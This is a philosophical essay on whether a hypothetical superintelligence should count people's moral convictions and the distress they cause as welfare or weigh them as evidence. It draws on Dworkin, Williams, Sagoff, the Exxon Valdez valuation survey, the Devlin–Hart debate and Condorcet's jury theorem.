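Utilitarians are neutral about ordinary tastes. They hold that someone who enjoys push-pin, a simple children's game, is as entitled to his pleasure as a poet is to poetry, without claiming that the two pastimes are equally good. Dworkin argued that they can't extend this neutrality to the Nazi, because his preference occupies the same logical space as utilitarianism. Their theory of justice doesn't cover the merits of push-pin, but it does specify how much Jewish people's preferences should count. If everyone's preferences weigh the same,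 the Nazi's theory is false and officials have a duty to oppose it, so they can't also have a duty to satisfy his preference as energetically as they would a taste for games.

Dworkin allowed that a utilitarian could offer her theory only as a method for people with rival political views to choose a constitution. She could then give the Nazi's vision of society equal weight in that choice without contradicting herself. But Dworkin was discussing utilitarianism as a theory of what a just society is, and hers would no longer be one.

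Dworkin extended the argument to sexual morality. People who want to forbid a sexual practice because they consider it degrading think some ambitions deserve less respect than others. A neutral utilitarian denies this, so she can't count their preference either. Dworkin proposed to protect minorities with a right to moral independence. Under this right, nobody may lose liberties or opportunities just because officials or fellow citizens think that person's opinions about how to live their own life are ignoble or wrong.

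Dworkin introduces rights of this kind to correct a welfare sum that prejudice would otherwise distort. Hart found it paradoxical that such rights would then gradually disappear as a society became more tolerant. Dworkin accepted that which rights people have depends on the rest of the political theory those rights belong to. A minority might still prefer a right that did not depend on how many people disliked its members.

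The argument about the Nazi already treats his preference as a claim that can be true or false. Unlike a craving for cake, his preference can contradict utilitarianism, but only because he believes that Jews are entitled to less. The utilitarian refuses to satisfy him because she thinks this belief is false, so she is judging whether he is right instead of treating his conviction as a matter of welfare.

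But her answer depends on assuming that utilitarianism is true. Chang notes that John Rawls's theory of justice also conflicts with utilitarianism, so she would have to disregard the political preferences of his followers along with the Nazi's. A morally uncertain system can't reject both so quickly. It might have a credence close to zero in Nazism, partly because Nazis believe so many factually false things about Jews, and a substantial credence in Rawls's theory. It would then have to justify those credences, which is harder than checking whether a theory is utilitarian.

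Dworkin also did not want officials to enforce moral convictions that turn out to be correct. The right to moral independence forbids banning pornography if the only plausible justification for the ban includes the claim that pornography is demeaning, "even though this hypothesis may, in fact, be true". It also forbids the ban if that justification relies on the pain of people who believe the claim. For conduct of this sort, he rejects both the enforcement premise and the welfare treatment. A superintelligence that respected the right therefore could not break up the household, even if it became nearly certain that the neighbours were correct.

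The political philosopher Brian Barry pointed out another oddity in counting convictions as preferences. In a remark that Chang quotes, he said that a utilitarian would seem "rather eccentric" to use Barry's judgement as an ingredient in his own judgement about social welfare. If Barry studies a housing policy and concludes that it would make people better off, the utilitarian might add a few units to the policy's score because Barry would like to see his conclusion followed. The utilitarian would then be mistaking an answer to his own question for a request.

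The oddity disappears if we treat disapproval as evidence about right and wrong. It is normal for a doctor to use a colleague's second opinion in forming her own judgement, but it would be eccentric for her to prescribe a drug partly because doing so would please the colleague.

Even so, Dworkin overstated his case when he called it contradictory to count the Nazi's preference. A utilitarian who counts a conviction she thinks false is in the awkward position that Chang described for Kaplow and Shavell, but she isn't contradicting herself. A nurse can know that a patient's terror of a harmless injection is groundless and still treat it as a reason to be gentle.

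### When the distress depends on the belief

The neighbours who object to the household make a claim about right and wrong, and many of them are also upset. Even if a superintelligence found that the claim was false, it would still have to decide how to respond to 700 unhappy people.

Williams approaches this problem through a story about Jim, a traveller in South America. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills the other one. The idea horrifies Jim. If his horror is only an unpleasant experience, it weighs almost nothing against nineteen lives. But Jim doesn't see it that way. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams treats such feelings as "indications" of what Jim thinks is right and wrong. Someone who calls Jim squeamish is telling him to think of his horror as mere discomfort, without answering his question about whether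 the killing would be wrong.

Williams then argued that utilitarians should ignore some distress completely. They should first compare the options without counting that distress. In the example of the minority, removal then only causes a loss of 100,000 units, so the majority's horror at the minority's presence is irrational by utilitarian standards. A consistent utilitarian who noticed such a feeling in herself would discount it, so it seems reasonable for her to discount it in everyone else. Williams suggested that pain should not count if people feel it only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. He also remarked that giving such feelings a lot of weight encourages them.

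The principle protects the minority, but it seems too strong. Suppose 300 airline passengers become convinced, against all the evidence, that an engine is about to fail. A pilot who lands early to end their terror isn't being absurd, and she is probably right if landing causes little trouble. So distress can count even when the belief behind it is false. Relieving the majority's distress in Williams's example is wrong because it means driving out people who have done nothing to deserve it.

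It would also be a mistake to ignore all distress that depends on moral beliefs. If the majority drove the minority out, part of the minority's suffering would be humiliation and anger that depend on their belief that they have a right to stay. A filter that removed the majority's disgust because it rests on a moral belief would have to remove these feelings too. Williams's version avoids the problem in his own example, because the minority is correct by utilitarian standards that it should stay.

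A morally uncertain system needs a rule for counting distress that may rest on a mistaken moral belief. Let p be the probability it assigns to the claim that it is wrong for three people to live as a married household. Suppose that the enforcement premise holds, and that a ban is worth 1,000 units if the claim is true. Whether or not it is true, the ban reduces the household's welfare by 500 units and relieves each of the 700 neighbours of one unit of distress. The table compares three rules.

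| What the system counts | Net gain from a ban | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The convictions as evidence, and no distress | 1,000p − 500 | −400 | −100 | 100 |
| The convictions as evidence, and all the distress | 1,000p + 200 | 300 | 600 | 800 |
| The convictions as evidence, and the distress multiplied by p | 1,700p − 500 | −330 | 180 | 520 |

Under the first rule, the ban wins only if p is above 0.5, but under the second it wins at every value of p. Even if the system put the probability that the neighbours were right at zero, it would still break up the household, because the neighbours' discomfort alone outweighs the household's loss. Treating their convictions as evidence therefore doesn't protect the household if the distress those convictions cause is counted in full in the welfare sum.

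The third rule adapts Williams's principle to uncertainty by counting distress in proportion to the probability that the belief behind it is true. The ban then wins if p is above 5/17, or about 0.29. For the household, this rule is better than the second but much worse than the first.

Counting both a conviction and the distress it causes isn't necessarily double counting. Someone who sees a robbery may be able to testify about it and may also need treatment for shock. Her testimony is evidence about what happened, while her shock is an effect of the robbery. Similarly, a neighbour's opinion is evidence about whether the household does wrong, while his sleeplessness is an effect of its presence.

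But the system can easily count the same thing twice by accident. The 1,000 units might already include the offence that the household causes. Or the system might treat the strength of the neighbours' distress as evidence of how serious the wrong is, then add the distress again as a harm. The clearest case is a neighbour who feels nothing, but whose preference the system counts as satisfied when the household breaks up. The system should leave out that unit of welfare because it rests only on his belief, which the system has already weighed as evidence.

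The system could ask neighbours who do suffer whether they would accept a pill that ended their distress and left the household alone. Those who would gladly take it want relief, which the system can often provide without burdening anyone else. But a neighbour who thinks the pill is beside the point wants the household to end even if it distresses nobody. He isn't giving his own distress as a reason for a ban, so the system has little cause to add it on his behalf.

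Many people would not fit either description. Dworkin considered people who object to passing pornographic posters on their way to the shops. Some may just dislike the sight, as they might dislike a pink house. Others detest themselves for being interested, or resent what their neighbours are getting away with. He doubted that anyone could separate the taste from the condemnation, and thought the obstacle was mainly conceptual, because our words for motives are too crude. If he is right, even a superintelligence with perfect access to the objectors' feelings might be unable to say how much of their distress would remain if they did not believe the posters were wrong.

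His solution was to let mixed feelings justify a restriction only if it does no serious damage to the people it affects, even in their own eyes. People might therefore have to travel to a particular district to buy pornography, provided they need go no further than people who want stereo equipment or second-hand books. But the three members of the household would regard its break-up as serious damage, so under this rule their neighbours' mixed feelings could not justify breaking it up.

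## Oil spills and wilderness: putting a price on moral conviction

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Most Americans had never been there and lost nothing they had ever used. The State of Alaska sued Exxon and commissioned economists and survey researchers to measure what the spill had cost the country as a whole. To do that, the researchers had to count people's concern for a place they would never visit as part of their welfare.

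Economists call the value that people place on something they don't use its existence value, or passive use value. People may hold such values for moral or nonmoral reasons. A woman in Ohio may simply enjoy knowing that there are otters in the Sound, and she may also think it wrong to let a company pollute a wild coast. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* suggests that such values may come from a desire to preserve nature for future generations or from a sense of stewardship. Dworkin would not have counted a wish on behalf of future generations, because he would have classed it as an external preference.

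A US federal appeals court ruled in 1989 that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive use, meaning the loss to people who value a place without using it (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*). This loss is hard to measure. An economist can infer what fishing is worth to an angler from how far he drives to do it, but passive use involves no behavior that anyone could observe.

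Contingent valuation fills the gap with a survey. Researchers describe a programme that would protect the place, state what it would cost each household, and ask people whether they would pay. The method is called "contingent" because the answers depend on the scenario described. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* notes that federal rules on toxic waste explicitly recognise the method, and lists surveys about the air at the Grand Canyon and the running of the Glen Canyon dam. Researchers later ran another for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, according to Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018).

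### The Exxon Valdez survey

The original report to Alaska's attorney general, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), describes 18 months of preparation, with seven discussion groups and four pilot surveys. The final face-to-face interviews lasted about 40 minutes. Interviewers spent almost half of that time describing the spill and a plan to prevent another.

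The interviewers told people that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that the bird populations should recover within three to five years. They showed photographs of living animals but none of oiled birds, because the researchers wanted any errors to make the final figure too low rather than too high. They said a similar spill was almost certain within ten years if nothing was done. They then described a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the Sound, funded by a special one-time tax on the oil companies and every household. Before asking for a vote, they listed good reasons to vote no, such as having more important things to spend the money on.

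Each person heard one of four prices, assigned at random.

| One-time cost to the household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

The interviewer then asked people who had voted for the plan about a higher price, and everyone else about a lower one. The survey had 1,043 interviews and a response rate of 75 per cent. Carson and colleagues estimated from it that the median household would pay $31, and multiplied this by the roughly 90 million English-speaking households to reach $2.8 billion. None of the households interviewed was in Alaska, so nearly all of this total was passive use value. By comparison, one estimate of the loss from missed recreation in the Sound was about $4 million.

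A welfare sum adds up what the plan is worth to everybody, so it would normally use the mean. The headline figure uses the median, the price at which half the households would vote yes, which makes it closer to a referendum result. The researchers preferred the median because the mean depended heavily on assumptions about the few people willing to pay most. Carson and colleagues calculated in their 2003 article that a cautious estimate of the mean would have produced $4.87 billion and a less cautious one $7.19 billion.

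They also admitted that their question was second best in theory. Because the public already owned the Sound, the correct question was how much money people would accept to let the damage happen. But people tend to find that question implausible, because they don't believe they personally have a right to sell a public resource. This moral and legal belief shaped the design of the survey.

Exxon spent over $2 billion on spill response and restoration, and settled with the state and federal governments for another $1 billion. The Coast Guard introduced an escort programme much like the one in the survey. When a tanker's steering later failed, its escort pushed it clear about 100 feet from the rocks.

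Exxon also paid for a conference at which economists attacked the method. The federal agency responsible for the rules on oil spill damage then convened a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel concluded that such surveys could provide useful information, including about passive use, if they followed strict guidelines.

The interviewers asked people to explain their votes. Of the 627 who would pay something, about two-thirds named particular things they wanted to protect, such as birds, sea otters or beaches, and only 8 per cent mentioned people who used the area. Of the 377 who rejected both prices they heard, a third said the oil companies should pay, a quarter said they couldn't afford it, and 8 per cent said it wasn't worth that much to them.

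A man who thinks that polluters should pay for pollution may care about the otters as much as anyone, but the survey records him as willing to pay little or nothing to save them. Before the interviewer asked for their reasons, about 18 per cent of people had already said that polluters should pay. The researchers recognised the problem and statistically removed the effect of this objection, which raised the median from $31 to $38. The correction estimates what the protesters would have paid if they had not held the moral view they were expressing.

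### Sagoff: citizens and consumers

Eight years before the spill, the philosopher Mark Sagoff described, in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), a conference in Lewiston, New York, where the government had buried radioactive waste from the wartime atomic bomb project. Parents said that leukaemia cases among local children terrified them. Officials replied that smokers ran greater risks. One speaker suggested that the townspeople would choose to live near the site if they knew the facts and could decide in a free market. The parents had asked whether anyone could justify what was happening to them, and an estimate of what they would pay to avoid it did not impress them.

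Sagoff argues that the speaker confused people's role as consumers, in which they try to get what they want for themselves, with their role as citizens, in which they try to do what they think is right or best for the community. Sagoff himself buys drinks in disposable bottles but urges his state senator to ban the bottles. He has no use for the Colorado squawfish but applauds the law that protects it. A survey of his shopping would not reveal his views on either policy.

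Sagoff argues that citizens who express a view are claiming it is true, and that other people can examine their reasons. The amount citizens would pay to see their view prevail doesn't affect whether it is true, just as no payment can make three the square root of six. Sagoff quotes economists who wrote that there is an "optimal number of abortions", and that opponents could eliminate abortion entirely if they felt strongly enough to outbid everyone who wanted one. The opponents believe that abortion is wrong, but their bid would show only how strongly they feel and how much money they have.

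His argument about respect is harder to answer. Cost-benefit analysis gives everyone's preferences the same standing, but respecting people also means listening to their opinions and responding intelligently. Sagoff notices that economists give reasons for their own belief that policy should be efficient. They don't ask each other how much they would pay for it, yet they ask everyone else to put a price on their beliefs. He thinks we should respect each person as "an advocate of ideas" and judge those ideas by the reasons for them.

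Keat's *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) reports that Sagoff later called the economists' error a "category-mistake", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. It means treating a thing as if it belonged to a different category. A court would make this mistake if it asked jurors, before they heard any evidence, how much they wanted a conviction, and then chose the verdict with the greater net benefit.

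The comparison with arithmetic supports Sagoff's position less than he wants, because he would settle environmental questions by legislative debate ending in a vote, and nobody would vote on the square root of six either. A vote makes sense if people have a right to share in decisions that bind them, or if a majority is more likely to be correct than one official. Sagoff relies mostly on the first reason, which would apply even if the majority were mistaken.

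The evidential treatment is consistent with his diagnosis, since it treats a conviction as a claim, but it could still fail his test of respect. A system that raised its credence a little for each objector, without asking why they objected, would be using people as measuring instruments. To treat them as advocates, it would have to examine their reasons. It might then accept a good argument that only one resident of Lewiston makes, or reject a bad one that a million people repeat.

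### Keat and Lenman: what the mistake does not settle

Keat accepts much of this, but he thinks Sagoff conflates two errors, treating a moral judgement as a preference and putting a price on something money can't measure. Someone may love a clean river because walking beside it makes her life better. She may also think that polluting it is a desecration, whether or not she ever sees it again. Only the second attitude is a judgement about what is right, so treating her view as a preference is a category mistake only in that case. But she may also refuse to put a price on her walks, just as most people would refuse to put a price on a friendship, because money can't measure that part of her own good. Her refusal to name a price therefore doesn't prove that she is acting on a moral conviction.

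Keat also doubts that citizens' values always favour nature. Sagoff asked his students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in a nearly wild part of Sequoia National Park. Many said they would gladly visit it, yet almost all said the government should not allow it. Sagoff took this as a conflict between what they wanted as consumers and what they believed as citizens. Keat suggests asking the students to weigh nature against the pleasure of everyone else who would enjoy the skiing. A student who then chose the resort for other people's sake would be no more selfish than one who chose the wilderness.

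Citizens might even decide, after a proper debate, to let cost-benefit analysis settle such questions. Keat points out that the method itself rests on a broadly utilitarian moral theory. An economist who defends it is also offering testimony, and a morally uncertain system should give some credence to his theory, as it does to the theory that wilderness matters in itself.

Sagoff's later book describes good public debate largely in terms of virtues, such as tolerance and a willingness to listen. Keat replies that a debate also needs criteria for what is relevant. A jury has rules of evidence, and scientists compare theories by how well they predict. Without such criteria, polite citizens could treat any consideration as a reason for or against a dam. A superintelligence weighing their testimony would have the same problem.

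Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, argues that economists cannot escape the category mistake by denying that moral claims describe anything beyond our preferences. He defends expressivism, the theory that someone who says "motherhood is good" expresses an attitude such as a preference without reporting that she has it, so her claim is not about her preferences. Lenman writes that if he wanted to exterminate people of other races, "that wouldn't make it OK". An expressivist therefore has no more reason than anyone else to measure right and wrong by adding up what people want.

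Showing that there are moral truths doesn't refute cost-benefit analysis either. A government might think its citizens mistaken and still believe that democracy obliges it to serve their wishes. Lenman therefore sees the dispute as political. He accepts that a survey of what people would pay can usefully inform public debate, provided that it doesn't replace the debate. He also cites the philosopher Donald Hubin's suggestion that people might be willing to pay to live in a society that did not decide certain issues by cost-benefit analysis, in which case the method's own results would favor not using it for those issues.

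### The economists' defence

The economist Raymond Kopp, a member of the Exxon Valdez team, replied to a similar attack by Sagoff on environmental economics. He says economists don't assume that people care only about goods and services. People also have preferences about how they behave and what their society is like, and acting on those preferences makes them better off. Kopp gives to charity on ethical grounds but gives less when money is short, because he also has an ethical preference for providing for his children. He reasons that if people trade their principles against other things, economists can study those trades like any others.

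Kopp applies this even to a character in George Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, who is ready to hang in another man's place. The character says he had no motive and no interest, and could not put another man's neck into the noose. According to Kopp, he was doing what he preferred, for his own benefit. As with Emma's gift to charity, this reading leaves no room for sacrifice. Kopp's own charity example doesn't show a benefit to the giver either. A parent who has promised to be in two places on the same evening must also give something up, but that doesn't make her promises a matter of taste.

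Kopp thinks the real dispute is about paternalism. Economists and philosophers could agree on a list of things that make a life go well, from material goods to friendship and religious belief, but they disagree about who should decide how much each item matters. Economists take the weights from people's own choices, and Kopp thinks philosophers want to impose theirs. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know better than the woman in Ohio what would make her happy. But someone can doubt her view about tankers without claiming to know anything about her happiness, and to that person it is a poor reply.

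The defence is stronger on practical grounds. An article on the spill in Choices (1993) argues that passive use values have the same basis in economic theory as other values, and that critics' only reason for excluding them was the difficulty of measuring them. Carson and colleagues point out that if these values were left out, a company could damage land the public had deliberately kept undeveloped and pay little or nothing.

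The evidential treatment can still give the otters value, because a system could conclude from people's testimony and arguments that killing them was a serious wrong. But a court that awards damages needs a dollar amount, and even a credence of 0.99 that the spill was wrong doesn't supply one. The survey does, which explains much of its appeal to governments.

### Evidence of welfare or evidence of wrongdoing

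Some economists no longer claim that satisfying a preference is what makes a person better off. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare economics doesn't need this claim, because it can treat preferences as evidence of what is good for people. That evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what serves them.

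This gives economists a good reason to respect a traveller's choice to pay extra for a window seat, but much less reason to treat a vote for the escort ships as a sign of the voter's welfare. If the woman in Ohio votes for the tax because she thinks the country owes it to the otters, she isn't thinking about her own interests, so her vote doesn't meet Hausman and McPherson's condition.

Her vote might still be evidence about whether the country has such a duty. But evidence about duty and evidence about welfare should come from different people. If a tanker captain votes against the plan because it would slow his voyages, his vote is excellent evidence about his own welfare and almost none about right and wrong. A stranger with nothing at stake may be a good judge of the moral question, even though her vote is little evidence of how her own life is going.

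The two treatments also respond differently to the number of people. If the United States had half as many households and the survey answers were otherwise the same, the estimate would fall from $2.8 billion to $1.4 billion, even though the spill had killed just as many birds. That is correct if the figure measures the loss to the people who care, since there would be half as many of them. But if their answers are evidence of how wrong it was to let the spill happen, having half as many answers should make the system a little less sure of its conclusion, not lead it to treat the wrong as half as serious.

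### What the odd answers mean

In a well-known survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil-covered ponds. The average answers were about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people valued birds as they value groceries, they should have offered much more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000.

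In *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found that people surveyed offered to pay about as much for a small part of a public programme as others offered for the whole. A separate group rated how much moral satisfaction people would get from contributing to various causes, and these ratings predicted which causes attracted larger offers. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents are buying the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and that a small cause can provide nearly as much of it as a large one.

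If they are right, the surveys are poor measures of welfare. Someone who pays $31 for a good feeling does benefit, but from contributing, and she could have got the same feeling by giving to a hospital. The $31 wouldn't measure what she lost because of the spill. It wouldn't measure a moral judgement either, since her satisfaction in supporting a cause is no more evidence of the cause's merit than the lewd's amusement was evidence about the novel.

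Carson and colleagues designed their survey to prevent this, for instance by telling people repeatedly that the ships would protect only Prince William Sound. People who expected the next spill to do more damage than the last would pay more, and those who doubted the plan would work would pay less. A repeat of the survey two years later produced almost identical results. The differences between respondents count against the idea that the answers were a fixed donation to a good cause. But comparing people who held different beliefs about the same spill gives weaker evidence than an experiment in which the researchers vary the size of the damage, and the article calls the evidence from the damage estimates only "suggestive".

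Indifference to numbers could also reflect a principle. A man who thinks nobody should foul a wild coast may give the same answer however many birds would die. But his answer may instead reflect a fixed amount he has set aside for good causes, or an inability to picture 200,000 birds. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and each implies a different way of counting his answer.

Refusals are just as ambiguous. Keat notes that many people decline to name any finite sum, or object to the question itself, and that economists tend to call such answers irrational or strategic. The Exxon Valdez survey asked people to vote at a stated price, so its results mostly don't reveal these refusals. People who found the question offensive could vote no or say they were unsure, and Carson and colleagues counted both answers as unwillingness to pay that amount.

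A more direct approach is to ask people whether their view is a moral one. In 2005 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested whether moral conviction is the same thing as a strong attitude. They asked people how extreme, important and certain their views on political issues were, and separately how far those views were connected to their core moral beliefs. People with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed, even after controlling for the strength of their attitudes. In groups that disagreed on a moralised issue, members were also less cooperative and had more difficulty agreeing on a procedure for resolving it.

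A lifelong football supporter can be passionate about his team and certain he will never switch, without thinking that supporters of other teams do wrong. Skitka's measures distinguish this kind of strong preference from moral conviction, which a question about price would not do. They would help a system decide which of the 700 neighbours are offering testimony about the household of three and which merely dislike it, although neighbours who knew how the system would use their answers could exaggerate.

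But the measures describe the people who hold convictions, not how reliable those convictions are. One person may be convinced it is wrong to ship oil through the Sound, and another that it is wrong to stop the tankers and put sailors and refinery workers out of a job. Both may refuse any payment to change their minds and prefer not to live near each other, yet at most one of them can be right about whether the tankers should sail.

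## The ban on homosexual acts: how much a majority's disapproval proves

Until 1967, sex between men was a crime in England, even for consenting adults at home. Defenders of the ban argued that most people thought such acts wrong. They were probably right about public opinion. A superintelligence that counts moral convictions as evidence would have to decide how much weight to give that opinion.

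In September 1957 a government committee under Sir John Wolfenden recommended that Parliament legalise homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* (1990) quotes the committee's principle that "immorality as such" is not the law's concern. The committee didn't have to decide whether the acts were wrong, because it rejected the premise that the law should enforce morality in private conduct. On its view, the majority's disapproval would not justify the ban even if the acts were immoral.

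Patrick Devlin, a senior judge, came to reject this principle, although he had little enthusiasm for the ban. In his evidence to the committee, quoted in the New York Review of Books, he said he thought that where there was no danger of corruption, the law did no good that outweighed the misery of exposure and prison. He could not recall ever imprisoning anyone in such a case. As a compromise, he proposed keeping the offence of buggery and abolishing the lesser ones. According to Dworkin (1966), in *Wolność a moralizm*, the Polish translation of his essay on the dispute, Devlin at first thought the committee's principle beyond question and planned a lecture on the other reforms it required, but changed his mind while preparing it.

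In *The Enforcement of Morals*, a lecture published in 1959, Devlin argued that shared moral beliefs are as necessary to a society as its government, and that a society may therefore use the law against immorality for the same reason it uses the law against treason. He would identify a society's morality by asking what any twelve people, drawn at random for a jury, could be expected to agree on after discussion, rather than by counting heads. These people need not give reasons, and their judgement may be largely a matter of feeling.

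Devlin set the limit of tolerance beyond mere dislike, where ordinary feeling reaches "intolerance, indignation and disgust", according to The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*. If people calmly and genuinely felt that homosexuality was "a vice so abominable that its mere presence is an offence", he did not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it. He also wanted the law to respect privacy and to act slowly, since the indignation might fade and leave the law without support.

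Devlin thought a society could defend the morality that holds it together even if that morality was mistaken, much as a country can require everyone to drive on the left without believing that the left is better. His argument fits neither of the two treatments, because he did not claim that a ban would make the objectors better off or, as Dworkin points out, that a large majority is probably right.

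H. L. A. Hart, who defended external preferences two decades later, led the opposition. Dworkin reports his reply to Devlin as a dilemma. If "society" has its usual meaning, it is absurd to think that every practice people find disgusting threatens its existence, and Devlin gave no evidence that homosexual acts did. If a society is just the moral beliefs its members hold at the moment, any change in those beliefs destroys it, but nobody has a good reason to preserve each passing set of beliefs by force.

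Devlin answered that he meant only that immorality, like subversion, can threaten society, so no kind of immorality is permanently beyond the reach of the law. Dworkin thought this exposed a trick. Devlin first uses public outrage to show that legislators may consider acting, then treats the same outrage as sufficient reason to act, so no one ever has to show that the danger is real.

Hart also distinguished positive morality, the moral opinions that a group actually holds, from critical morality, the opinions that someone could reasonably defend. He objected that Devlin would enforce positive morality even when it rested on ignorance or prejudice. A system that weighs convictions as evidence uses positive morality to try to find out what critical morality is. Most theorists in the 1960s thought Hart had won outright. But Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*,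 notes that when a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book in 2013, well over half the contributors thought Devlin had the better argument.

### Dworkin's test of a moral position

Devlin had a second argument, which Dworkin took more seriously. If homosexuality became common and open, it might change institutions that most people value, such as the family. Legislators would have to decide whether to protect those institutions by restricting somebody's liberty, which is easier to justify if nobody has a moral right to do what the law would forbid. So they need to know whether it is immoral. They can't learn this from science and can no longer rely on a church, so Devlin concluded that in a democracy they should follow the moral consensus.

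Dworkin was willing to suppose that the community's morality should count, but he objected to Devlin's "idea of what counts as the community's morality", which he called "shocking and wrong" (quoted in Guest, 2014, *Objectivity in Law and Morality*). In his view, Devlin had mistaken a report of strong feeling for a report of moral belief.

Dworkin imagines a man who says he will vote against a candidate because the candidate is homosexual and homosexuality is immoral. His friend disagrees and suspects him of prejudice. If the man can show that he holds a genuine moral position, the friend should accept that he is entitled to vote on it, while still thinking him mistaken. To show this, the man must give a reason, though not necessarily a theory. Dworkin rules out four kinds of reason. The last column of the table shows what each would imply for a system that weighs testimony, a use Dworkin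 did not have in mind.

| Reason offered | Why Dworkin rejects it | Its value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice: "they aren't real men" | It treats people as morally inferior for traits they can't control | Little, if the speaker would condemn the group whatever its members did |
| Aversion: "they make me sick" | A moral position should justify the feeling, not the other way round | Depends on whether the feeling is a response to something wrong |
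| False factual belief: "it weakens the body" | The claim is too implausible to meet the speaker's own standards of evidence | None until the speaker has the facts and judges again |
| Parroting: "everyone knows it's a sin" | The speaker has no conviction of his own | None beyond that of the source |

The third ground excludes much of the majority's disapproval. Harvard Political Review's *Does Homophobia Count As Morality?* lists claims by opponents of homosexuality, including that gay people are mostly paedophiles and that they were responsible for the September 11 attacks. Guest cites the emperor Justinian, who is supposed to have condemned homosexuality because he believed it caused earthquakes. Devlin later conceded that a legislator could ignore that belief as irrational.

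A reason that survives these exclusions must also be sincere and consistent with the speaker's other views. Someone who condemns homosexuality because the Bible does, but has no objection to sex outside marriage, must explain the difference. If he says that sex outside marriage is now common and accepted, he must also believe that an immoral practice becomes moral when enough people take it up. A man who condemns homosexuals for not having children must also condemn bachelors. Even a claim that an act is wrong in itself has to fit the speaker's other beliefs about what can be wrong in itself. Hardly anyone would accept, for example, that swimming or photography is wrong in itself.

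Dworkin designed the test to decide which views deserve respect in a democracy, and it doesn't always pick out the views that are likely to be true. A man who consistently follows a mistaken religious text passes, while someone who repeats a wise aunt's conclusion without knowing her reasons fails, even though the conclusion may be correct. A system should give that person's report whatever weight it would give the aunt's own.

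Excluding prejudice also depends on the moral claim that nobody is worth less because of traits they can't control. If a system uses that claim to screen testimony, the result isn't neutral. Dworkin accepted that people will disagree about what counts as prejudice. He denied that this makes the word meaningless, just as disagreement about whether someone is jealous doesn't show that jealousy doesn't exist. That seems right, but the system still has to estimate how likely its filter is to be correct.

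### What seventy objectors prove

Suppose a system starts with even odds on whether homosexual acts are wrong, and polls 100 adults. Seventy say the acts are wrong and thirty say they are not. Each person's reliability, r, is the probability that they answer correctly, whichever answer is correct.

A given person says the acts are wrong with probability r if they are wrong, and with probability 1 − r if they are not. Each "wrong" multiplies the odds that the acts are wrong by r/(1 − r), and each "not wrong" divides the odds by the same number. If people judge independently, the odds end up at r/(1 − r) raised to the power of the margin, which is the number of people who say "wrong" minus the number who say "not wrong". With r at 0.55, the ratio is 11/9, the margin is 40, and the odds come to about 3,000 to 1.

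People who are barely better than a coin toss have produced near certainty. But small changes in the assumptions destroy the result.

| Assumption about the 100 people | Odds that the acts are wrong |
|---|---|
| All judge separately, r = 0.55 | about 3,000 to 1 |
| Each side repeats a single source, r = 0.55 for each source | 1 to 1 |
| The 70 follow seven preachers, ten to each; the 30 judge separately; r = 0.55 | about 1 to 100 |
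| All judge separately, r = 0.45 | about 1 to 3,000 |

In the second row, there are only two independent judgments, and they cancel out. In the third, the majority follows seven preachers, while the thirty people on the other side each judged independently, so most of the independent judgments go against the majority. In the last row, everyone is slightly less likely to be right than a coin toss, so a majority for condemnation is strong evidence that the acts are innocent.

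The system won't know which row applies. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident that r is 0.55 and otherwise thinks that r is 0.45 because everyone shares some prejudice. The odds then come to just under 4 to 1. Polling another million people who split in the same way would never raise them above 4 to 1, because the system can't be more confident in the crowd's verdict than in the crowd's reliability, and the poll can't show whether the crowd is reliable.

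A lopsided result is also a reason for the system to doubt its assumptions. If 100 people judge separately and each is right 55 per cent of the time, about 55 should be right. Seventy or more would be right in fewer than two polls in a thousand. When 70 agree, they are more likely to be much better judges than the system assumed, or to agree because of something they share, such as their schooling.

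The idea that a majority can be more reliable than its members goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person votes sincerely, judges independently of the others, and has the same probability of being right, which is above one half but below certainty. With three or more voters, the majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority among 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority among 1,001 voters more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority almost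 certain to be wrong.

Later versions let voters differ in reliability, as long as the average stays clearly above one half. Independence is harder to secure. It requires that, given the correct answer, one person's judgment provides no further clue to another's. People can violate this without copying each other. Two men brought up in the same church may each read the same verse, think hard about it and sincerely conclude that homosexuality is wrong. Both pass Dworkin's test against parroting, but their judgments are not independent, because a misleading verse would have misled them both.

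Guest's account of Dworkin distinguishes a consensus, in which people hold the same convictions for their own reasons, from a convention, which exists because people follow each other. People who think rape is wrong would talk about violence, pain and domination, and hardly any would give everybody else's opinion as the reason. A consensus is much better evidence than a convention, even if some people in it learned their reasons from the same books.

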